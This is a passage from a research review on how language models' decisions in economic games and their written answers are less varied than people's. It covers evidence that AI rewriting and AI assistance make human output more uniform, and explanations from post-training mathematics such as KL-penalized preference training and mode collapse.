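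Teo's explanation is that a model recalls a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and then sticks to it. A higher temperature widens the cluster around that level but does not create the other clusters that people form. But pooling models with different settings raised a measure of relative dispersion from 0.109 for a single setting to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. This evidence about the mechanism is indirect and comes from one older model family, but it suggests that much of the missing variation comes from differences in how people approach a game, and that random variation in a single player's choices can't replace those differences.

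### Auctions and newspaper orders

In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) tested the versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet available in March 2025 on two business decisions. For each model, they created 40 players with the age, sex, race and field of study of real participants.

In the first task, a seller auctions one item in each of 60 rounds and sets a reserve price, the lowest acceptable bid, from 0 to 100. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is greater. If all bids are below the reserve price, the seller earns nothing.

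In the second task, the newsvendor problem, a seller orders newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, and the price and cost of a newspaper change from round to round. Feng and colleagues report only GPT-4o's results for this task.

The table gives the average choice, the standard deviation and the entropy, a measure of variety that is higher when players spread their choices more evenly across more values.

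| Task | Player | Average | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | People | 27.3 | 23.2 | 5.08 |
| Auction | GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 1.43 |
| Auction | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.8 | 2.92 |
| Auction | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 8.2 | 2.96 |
| Newsvendor | People | 163.8 | 61.3 | 4.56 |
| Newsvendor | GPT-4o | 158.4 | 20.6 | 1.71 |

An entropy of 5.08 bits corresponds to about 34 equally common prices, and 1.43 bits to fewer than three. The newsvendor result shows most clearly why comparing averages isn't enough. GPT-4o's average order was within 4% of the human average, but the standard deviation of its orders was only a third of the human figure.

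Feng and colleagues interpret the models' choices as rational, profit-maximizing behaviour, and the prompts did tell the models to maximize profit. This interpretation is convincing for the newsvendor task, because GPT-4o's orders stayed close to the theoretical optimum while people's fluctuated widely. Some of the variation in people's orders is presumably error.

The auction is a different matter. Auction theory says that the most profitable reserve price r satisfies

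r = (1 − F(r)) / f(r)

where F(r) is the probability that a bidder values the item at less than r, and f is the corresponding density. Under the distribution described in the auction instructions, F(v) = (v/100)^(1/3), so the best reserve price is about 42 for any number of bidders. The models' averages were between 16 and 23. With a single bidder, GPT-4o set a price of about 2 on average, which gives the item away for almost nothing. The models were more consistent than people, but they were consistently too low.

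Instructions can change the average and the spread separately. When Feng and colleagues told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to seek risk in the auction, the standard deviation of its prices rose to 22.8, almost the human level, but its average price rose to 63.3, more than twice the human average. The same instruction moved GPT-4o's average newspaper order to 275 and made its orders less varied.

### How an average can hide uniform choices

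Two papers from 2026 show that a study can find large differences or striking similarities between models and people without establishing whether models vary as people do.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in the ultimatum game. They varied the sum at stake from $10 to $10,000, whether the model decided for itself or advised a person, and whether the responder was a person or another AI. This made 16 prompts for the proposer. They planned to run each prompt 100 times but settled on 50 because the answers varied so little.

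| Model | Average share offered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% |

Araujo and Uhlig did not test human subjects, but in earlier experiments people offered slightly over 40% on average, and the most common offer was an equal split. Llama 3.3 70B seems to match people best, but its average combines very different answers to different prompts. At a stake of $10, it offered about 92% when it played for itself against another AI and about 20% when it advised a person in the same position. The average over all six models, 39.7%, is also close to the human average, although the individual models range from 7.5% to 67.9%.

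Most of these models' offers vary a lot when the 16 prompts are pooled, but much of that variation comes from differences between the prompts. The stake and the types of player explained 94% of the variation in the DeepSeek model's offers, 89% for Gemma and about 85% for the two Llama models. They explained only 29% for GPT-5 mini and 14% for Mistral, the two models whose answers to a single prompt varied most.

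The models in Taubenfeld and colleagues' dilemmas agreed with one another, but models disagree sharply in the ultimatum game. Each one still usually gives the same answer when asked again. Most of the six models in the game are small open models, and an offer can be any share of the money, whereas the dilemmas allowed only two answers. Agreement between models probably depends on the task and on which models a researcher includes.

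*What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), studied open models in a version of the dictator game. Gemma 3 gave nothing in every run, and Llama 4 Maverick usually gave little or nothing. Most of the others gave close to half, well above the 28% that people give on average.

Some models' answers clustered near nothing and near half, where human gifts also peak, but these clusters came largely from differences in the wording of the prompt. Llama 4 Scout recommended giving about 1% when it advised the dictator, but gave about 45% when the prompt cast it as the dictator. People produce two peaks even when they all receive the same instructions, because some are more generous than others.

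The model of choice that Cook and colleagues fitted to the data helps to separate the average from the spread. For a dictator who gives away a share p of no more than half, the value of the choice is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p)

The first term is the money the dictator keeps. The second is a penalty for keeping more than the other player gets, and α measures how strongly the dictator dislikes that. A further term covers gifts of more than half. Raising p slightly costs the dictator the amount of the increase but reduces the penalty by 2α times that amount. So a dictator does best to keep everything if α is below 0.5 and to split equally if it is above 0.5. A slight change in α across 0.5 therefore moves the preferred gift from nothing to half.

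The researchers then added random variation to the choices. α mainly determines where choices centre, and a second parameter, λ, determines how widely they scatter. The researchers estimated α at about 1.5 or higher for eight of nine models and concluded that most models dislike inequality more than people do. They gave no human value of λ, so this comparison doesn't show whether the models varied less than people.

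### Models that vary almost as much as people

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, measured the spread directly. They collected 100 answers from each of four models for five decisions in the dictator, ultimatum, public goods and bomb risk games, and used Mei and colleagues' data for people. For each decision, they divided the standard deviation by the width of the range of possible choices, then averaged the results.

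| Player | Spread, as a share of the range | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| People | 23.1% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.0% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.0% | 0.3 |

The small Llama model varied nearly as much as people did. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 in every dictator game and would accept as little as $1 in every ultimatum game. The models ran at different temperatures, which makes them harder to compare, and DeepSeek's low temperature may account for some of its uniformity. But temperature can't explain why GPT-4o varied less than Llama, because GPT-4o ran at the higher temperature.

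Llama's choices varied almost as much as people's, but they were often not the ones people commonly made. Llama failed the behavioural Turing test, which rewards common human choices, in two of the games, while GPT-4o passed in all of them. A model's standard deviation can be close to the human one even when its choices peak at quite different points.

The evidence is mixed on whether models vary less as they become more capable. One reason to think they do is that GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are all older or smaller models, as was the GPT-3.5 version that came closest to people in Xie and colleagues' tests. But every model in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study was far more uniform than people on divisive dilemmas, including Gemma 3 1B, which has only a billion parameters. Among the Qwen 2.5 models in Teo's public goods game, the larger ones varied slightly more in the first round.

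Models can also come close to the human distribution of choices, but in the two studies described here, researchers had to give them human data first. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human results, and it then matched people in the 11–20 game. When Feng and colleagues showed GPT-4o the first 30 rounds of a person's auction and asked it to continue, the standard deviation of its prices rose to about 22, close to the human 23.

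### How general is the pattern?

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) tabulates fifteen studies of models in strategic games, published between 2022 and 2026. Teo finds the direction of the differences strikingly consistent, with models fairer, more cooperative or closer to game theory's predictions than people. That description is loose, because the fair choice is often the opposite of the one game theory predicts. In the ultimatum game, a fair proposer offers half, while basic game theory predicts an offer of almost nothing.

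The table contains little evidence about spread. Two of the fifteen studies had no human comparison, and a third measured how people change their play when they face a model. Of the remaining twelve, only one has an entry about variety. In that study, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that models were less varied than people in a simulated market. The other entries mostly concern averages or how well models play.

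Teo seems to have worked largely from abstracts, so the models in a study may have varied less than people even if the table has no entry on spread. For example, the table lists Mei and colleagues' study as evidence that models are more generous and cooperative, but GPT-4 also made the same choice every time in that study's dictator game. The table can show how widely researchers have reported shifted averages, but not how common reduced spread is.

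Some studies compare models only with the most common human answer, so they measure neither the average nor the spread. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models classic psychology questions, such as whether to take $500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000. They classed an answer as human-like if it was irrational and most people give it. On six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Opus gave four human-like answers and the older Claude 2 gave one. Bini and colleagues conclude that more advanced models answer such questions more like people do.

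The literature therefore contains fewer direct measurements of spread than its size suggests, and many are of models from 2024 or early 2025. The newest models in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. The slightly newer models in *CogGym* differed widely from one another, so researchers need to measure a particular model's spread on the task they are studying.

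## Are models' written answers also too alike, and do they make users more alike?

Much of the research on homogenization (outputs or choices becoming more alike than those of a human comparison group) is about writing rather than decisions. Researchers have studied two possible effects, either of which could occur without the other: models' answers to open-ended requests may be too similar to one another, and people who use AI may produce more similar work.

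### The "Artificial Hivemind"

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as writing a joke about electric cars or suggesting a feature for a smartwatch. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. The list can be treated as an arrow, or vector, and texts with related content get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts with vectors a and b is

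similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the dot product and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other.

When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen from January 2025 wrote an identical motto for a social media page. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues saw just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

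The models' answers were almost as similar for requests that seemed to leave more room for variety. Three annotators judged how many reasonable answers each open-ended request had, and about a third of their ratings were "more than 20". Answers to requests that got this rating from at least one annotator had an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the rest.

Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity between answers paired at random from the whole collection, which was 0.1 to 0.2. They did not collect people's answers to the same requests.

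### How similar should answers to the same request be?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs of answers are too easy a comparison. For example, an answer about a fictional religion and one about oxygen in the air share no topic, vocabulary or format. Any writer who sticks to the topic, human or machine, would look repetitive by comparison.

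They propose comparing pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". From the original answers of 43 of the models, they found such pairs in two ways. They grouped the answers by their embeddings and took pairs from different groups. They also had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer from its text alone.

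| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by Claude) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different groups of embeddings | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, same model (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 61% |

Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas still pass the 0.8 threshold, so much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured comes from answering the same request. But their same-request pairs passed 1.9 to 3.1 times as often as the different-idea pairs, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

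That ratio is rough. The 61% comes from a test that used a sampling method meant to increase variety, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the figure for ordinary sampling is at least as high. Jiang and colleagues call the 61% a share of pairs, but the accompanying chart appears to show average similarities for whole sets of answers. If so, the ratio compares averages with individual pairs.

It is also unclear what the ratio implies about people. Some pairs of answers to the same request repeat an idea, so these pairs as a group were bound to be more similar than pairs chosen for having different ideas. The same would be true of human answers, because people repeat one another's ideas too.

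Another of the original measurements also lacks a human comparison. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight of the 25 models on average, which they took as a sign that models are hard to tell apart. The number would be one if every model's answers were completely distinct. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Nobody knows what it would be for 25 people with different styles, so eight could be high or low by comparison.

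### What the river metaphor shows

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1. Of the 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river. Excluding answers that offered several metaphors without settling on one, the share was 85.1%. In the answers from the original 43 models, it was 90.2%.

However, the answers did not form two clusters. Only 3.3% of the original answers used weaving, the supposed second cluster, while 4.5% compared time to a thief and the rest were scattered over many other comparisons. Time was also a favourable example for the hivemind claim, because individual models repeated themselves more on it than on any of the other 11 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues had fixed in advance.

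The 80.5% is strong evidence that these models concentrate on one metaphor, and it doesn't depend on embeddings or thresholds. But it doesn't show that the models are less varied than people. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small pilot study, but dropped the results because they suspected that most of the answers they had paid people to write came from AI.

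They reach no verdict on whether the hivemind is real, concluding only that "the published evidence does not establish it". That is a weaker claim than saying the effect is absent, and their own data reproduce one of the main measurements. The average similarity between answers from the same model was again about 0.8 with the newer models.

### Studies with a human comparison

Two other studies did compare models with people. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, used standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for an object. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that they tested 22 chatbots and 102 people. An individual chatbot did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than people's. The difference remained after Wenger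 and Kenett controlled for how models and people structure their answers. It also can't be explained by comparing one model with many people, because they tested many models. They caution that the result may not extend to other creative tasks.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public collection that includes volunteers' written answers, usually about three per prompt. They ran each prompt 50 times on each of 23 open models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, and used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

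| Answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, run repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The fair comparison is between different models and different people, because no one asked the same person 50 times. By that standard, models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages, and people were more alike in Basque. The gap between a single model and people was larger in languages the model could translate into well. It may therefore grow as models improve, although this correlation doesn't establish the cause.

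The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585, which complicates the result because longer answers to the same prompt may overlap more. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and found almost the same gap, but they checked this only for repeated answers from one model, not for answers from different models. Cutting also meant comparing the openings of most of the models' answers with human answers that were mostly complete.

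Shared style may also explain part of the gap. The average similarity between people's answers was 0.657, lower than the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for model answers with *different* ideas. The prompts differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that models' answers resemble one another partly because they share a length and tone. Models' written answers are likely more alike than people's, but it is unclear from embeddings how much of that similarity comes from repeated ideas.

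### When AI rewrites people's text

Similarity between models matters more if using them also makes people more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. They found that AI rewriting reduces the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%, which lowers the standard deviation by about 11% to 29%.

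This result comes from a sample of the 880,000 texts. Sourati and colleagues picked 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research papers written before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them. For the two instructions they report most fully, rephrasing and correcting grammar, the variance fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text, and ten of the falls were statistically significant. It rose when Llama corrected the grammar of the research papers.

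The experiment shows what happens to writing if people accept a model's version unchanged. It had no users who could reject a suggestion or restore their own phrasing. The three models are also old now.

Most of the 880,000 texts belong to a separate analysis of trends in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. In all three, writing complexity became less varied after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The evidence that AI caused this is weaker. Variation in abstracts had begun to fall before ChatGPT, though it fell faster afterwards. Earlier AI use helped to predict later variance in stories and abstracts, but not significantly in news.

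Rewriting also made some of the writers' traits harder to infer. Sourati and colleagues trained software to infer traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from people's original texts, then applied it to the rewritten ones. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average. The largest fall was for age, from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from random guessing. The software also misclassified Republicans as Democrats more often after a rewrite. Rewriting can therefore make people's politics look more alike in their writing even if their views haven't changed.

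### When AI helps people come up with ideas

In the rewriting experiment, the writers had already decided what to say, and the models mostly kept the meaning. AI may affect people differently when they have not yet settled on an idea. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, described in PsyPost's *New study on AI-assisted creativity reveals an interesting social dilemma*, people wrote stories with or without ideas from AI. Outside readers rated the AI-assisted stories higher, but these stories were also more similar to one another and to the AI's ideas.

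de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 results from 19 such studies, which compared people working with AI and people working without it. They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts it at d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen AI-assisted result would have a higher score than an unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

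The effect was largest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and smaller in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common also showed the effect, but weakly. In a few studies, people's ideas still seemed more alike on a new task after they had stopped using AI. Dolan stresses that this evidence is tentative and comes from a small group of studies.

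The meta-analysis covers divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art, none of which is a choice between fixed options or a measure of opinion. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review led by Sourati, extends the concern to reasoning and points of view, on the grounds that people now use models to work out and justify ideas as well as to record them. This argument is plausible, but it is not experimental evidence about what people decide or believe.

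### From written answers to decisions

Decisions with fixed options avoid most of the problems in measuring text. Two choices are either the same or different, so a researcher needs neither an embedding nor a threshold. The human comparison is also simple to calculate. If a share p of people choose each option, two people picked at random make the same choice with probability

sum over options of p²

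In the invented dictator game, two people make the same choice 22% of the time, while two runs of the model that always gives nothing agree 100% of the time. A shared topic or a chatty style can't explain the difference. Taubenfeld and colleagues could make this kind of comparison for advice because they had people's votes on every dilemma.

Similarity between written answers is a poor substitute for data on decisions. Two answers can use nearly the same words but recommend opposite actions, or recommend the same action in very different words. Schaeffer and colleagues found that cosine similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers express the same idea. A cosine similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would make the same decision.

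Uniform advice also doesn't always make users' decisions more uniform. Suppose people are evenly split between two options, a model always recommends the first, and 30% of users follow it regardless of what they would otherwise have chosen. Then 65% choose the first option, and the chance that two users agree rises from 50% to about 55%. But if 80% of people had preferred the second option, 56% would still choose the second option after the same advice, and the chance of agreement would fall from 68% to about 51%. The effect depends on how many people follow the advice and what they would have chosen without it, so measuring it requires an experiment in which some people decide with AI advice and others without.

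## Why do models' choices bunch together?

Models' choices bunch together largely because of the training that turns a base model into an assistant. A base model is trained to predict text, so it tends to reproduce the variety of its sources. Training on human preferences then favours whichever answer people like best, and can make the model almost always give an answer that only a small majority prefers. Other stages of training also reduce variety, and step-by-step reasoning sometimes does too.

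### Why base models vary

Developers train a base model to get a high log score on each next token. Suppose a sentence continues with A in 60% of documents and B in 40%, and nothing earlier in the text shows which is coming. The model then gets its best average score by assigning a probability of 60% to A and 40% to B.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%, lowering the probability of its most likely answers would improve its training score. They argue that training usually makes such easy improvements. In their experiments, confidence roughly matched accuracy for base models that answered directly, but not for models further trained with reinforcement learning. These were factual questions, so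 the results don't show that base models reproduce divided opinions, but the same training score also applies to questions of opinion.

Base models are still imperfect copies of a population, partly because the people who write about a decision are not a random sample of those who face it. Base models also have trouble matching a distribution that the prompt states explicitly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, three base models were given exact target percentages, and their answers differed from the targets by an average total variation distance of about 0.20.

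### How preference training sharpens a distribution

In preference training, raters compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers usually convert these comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

share of raters who prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 60% of raters prefer A, the difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4) = log(1.5), or about 0.41.

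The developer then trains the model to earn a high reward. To stop it from drifting too far, the developer subtracts a penalty based on how much its probabilities differ from those of a reference model, which is the same model before this stage:

objective = average reward − β × KL(model, reference)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here averaged over the answers of the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model chooses A with probability q and the trained model does so with probability p. Raising p slightly changes the average reward at a rate of r_A − r_B. It changes the penalty at a rate of β times the gap between the new and old log odds. The best p is where the two rates are equal:

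log(p / (1 − p)) = log(q / (1 − q)) + (r_A − r_B) / β

With any number of options, the same reasoning gives

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

The table shows the result when the reference model chooses A 60% of the time and 60% of raters prefer A.

| β | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 61% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 99% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% |

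Without a penalty, the average reward rises with p, so the model that maximizes it always chooses A. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* criticizes plain reward maximization for this reason.

Even with β at 1, the model chooses A more than 60% of the time, because the majority preference counts twice, once in the reference model and once in the reward. If the reference model had been split evenly, training with β at 1 would have made the model choose A exactly 60% of the time.

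The same thing happens in the invented dictator game if the reference model matches the human distribution and raters favour each gift in proportion to how common it is. With β at 1, training squares each gift's share and rescales the results, just as a temperature of 0.5 does. As a result, the model gives nothing in more runs and the average gift falls.

Raters may also approve of choices they would not make. A person who keeps all the money may still want an assistant to recommend an equal split. In the invented distribution, 35% give nothing and 20% give half. With β at 0.1, giving half would become more likely than giving nothing if just 51.4% of raters preferred it. Preference training can therefore change which choice a model makes most often, as well as narrow its range of choices. This may be why GPT-4 split the money equally every time, although the most common human gift is nothing.

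### Is the narrowing built in?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that mode collapse, where output concentrates on one or a few answers, is often the correct solution to the training objective. They describe 0.001 as a common value for β, the weight on the KL penalty. At that value, if two answers were equally likely before training, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

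But when two answers earn the same reward, the formula leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, whatever the value of β. In training on mathematics problems, for example, every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong answer 0, so a correct but unusual method stays as rare relative to the usual one as it was before training.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to conclude that the penalty *prevents* mode collapse, since every option that the reference model might choose keeps some probability. The two papers agree on the mathematics but mean different things by collapse. An option with one chance in 10^43 is still possible, but in practice it will never be chosen.

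GX-Chen and colleagues' title, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, is still a little strong in saying "designed to". Their own examples include penalties strong enough to preserve several peaks, and the abstract of the conference version limits the claim to common settings such as a weak penalty or equal rewards.

GX-Chen and colleagues also show that a flexible model can match all the peaks of its target whether training minimizes a divergence or its reverse, so the outcome depends on whether the rewards and the penalty leave several peaks in the target. This undermines a popular explanation, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, that learning from examples minimizes a divergence that punishes a model for missing any peak, while reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse divergence, which lets the model settle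 on one. They show that this contrast holds for models too simple to represent several peaks.

### Raters' liking for typical text

Preference training could narrow a model's answers even if raters thought them equally good on the merits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters also favour familiar, predictable text. They write the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(reference probability)

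where a positive α means that raters like an answer more if the base model finds it more likely. Putting this into the formula for the trained model, and comparing only answers of equal quality, gives

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β)

This is the same operation as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + α/β), except that it is built into the model's weights. Even at a temperature of 1, the model behaves like its reference model at a lower temperature.

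To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models measured typicality.

This is good evidence that raters like typical text, but it doesn't show that this preference is always a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable. The estimates also depend on the rating scale and on an average over the tokens in each answer, so they don't measure how much any particular assistant's distribution has narrowed.

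### Where in training variety disappears

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested OLMo 2, an open model family, at each stage of its training. The researchers asked the model to choose at random according to stated percentages, then measured how far its choices were from those percentages, using total variation distance.

| Stage completed | Distance from target |
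|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| Training on example answers | 0.321 |
| Training on preferences | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.442 |

More training alone is not enough to make models' choices bunch together. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, but without instruction training, scored 0.168 (lower is better), slightly better than its base model at 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540. Preference training is not necessary for bunching either. A Mistral model whose developer describes only training on examples also did much worse than its base model, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.20.

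The sharpening formula does not cover training on examples, which uses the same score as next-token prediction. That score rewards a model for matching the variety in its examples, but the examples may vary little. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this with Olmo 3, a later release in the same family. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning texts written by just two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a broader mix. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured variety by the distance between the answers' embeddings.

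| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples | −62% | −38% |
| Training on preferences | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Training on examples removed the most variety from both versions, but how much each stage removed varied with the data. A third version, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93% of the base model's variety. That fits GX-Chen and colleagues' result for equal rewards, but this version may also have kept more variety because training changed it less. Its stories were no better than the base model's.

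Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone, only 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that answers varied much less in the post-trained version of a model from another family, Qwen3-14B, than in the base version. Ten answers to the same question fell into an average of 3.58 groups for the post-trained version and 9.26 for the base version. However, the groups were based on shared word pairs, so two phrasings of the same answer could count as different.

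Models' choices often bunch together, but not always. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary more than the data they should match.

### When post-training helps

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on questions from 20 collections of human answers. Its score is 0 for an even split over the options and 100 for a perfect match with the human answers. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank on questions where people were more divided, reached zero at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss above that.

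Hu and colleagues statistically separate two effects of post-training. Better use of the instructions added 6.46 points on average, and lower variety took away 1.74. But they read the base models' option probabilities directly, while they asked the post-trained models to state a distribution. Post-trained models usually describe more variety than they show in their own choices, so this comparison probably understates how much post-training harms those choices on divisive questions.

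### Can base models predict people better?

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 open base models, from 23 families, with post-trained versions by the same developers. The models had to predict 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game that last several rounds:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide money that loses value each round.
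- In persuasion, a seller describes a product in each of 20 rounds, and a buyer decides whether to believe the description and buy.
- In price negotiation, players can accept an offer, reject it or leave for another partner.
- In the repeated games, people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

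The people played against language models but either did not know this or knew only that it was possible. For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave a model the rules and the history of the game so far and recorded the probability it gave each option. They then calculated the correlation between those probabilities and what people did. In each pair, the model with the higher correlation won.

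For each kind of game, they left out a pair of models if either one put less than 80% of its probability on the available choices, or if both had correlations below 0.3. The table also includes two tests without repeated play. One used 2,416 one-shot games with two options per player, and the other used 1,001 choices between two lotteries.

| Task | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
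| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons in the games with several rounds. Prompt format doesn't explain this, because they won about five times as often as post-trained models whether both received plain text or both received the chat format. Post-trained models won by 4.1 to 1 in the one-shot games and by 2.2 to 1 on the lotteries.

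The same reversal appeared within the longer games. In bargaining, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. Negotiation and persuasion showed the same pattern. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be only a difference between datasets, or to mean that post-training simply damages a model's knowledge of human behaviour.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes a model's choices more like the behaviour people approve of and less like what people actually do. Approved behaviour is a fairly good guide to what people do in a simple, isolated decision, but over several rounds people bluff and retaliate. In the one-shot games, human choices correlated at 0.62 with game theory's equilibrium predictions. The average correlation was 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models.

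This explanation fits the results, but there are others. Textbooks discuss many one-shot games, so post-training may reinforce textbook answers. A base model may also be better at continuing the pattern of a player's earlier moves, and the first round has no pattern to continue.

### Why correlation doesn't measure spread

Shapira and colleagues link their findings to the sharpening formula, but a correlation cannot show whether a model's choices are too uniform. It measures whether the model's probabilities rise and fall with people's, but not how high they are or how far they move. Suppose people and three models choose between two lotteries in each of three problems. The table gives the share of choices that go to the first lottery.

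| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Correlation with people | Average total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 50% | 70% | – | – |
| Model X | 30% | 50% | 70% | 1 | 0 |
| Model Y | 49% | 50% | 51% | 1 | 0.13 |
| Model Z | 10% | 50% | 90% | 1 | 0.13 |

All three models have a perfect correlation. But model Y is too evenly split on the first and third problems, and model Z is too uniform.

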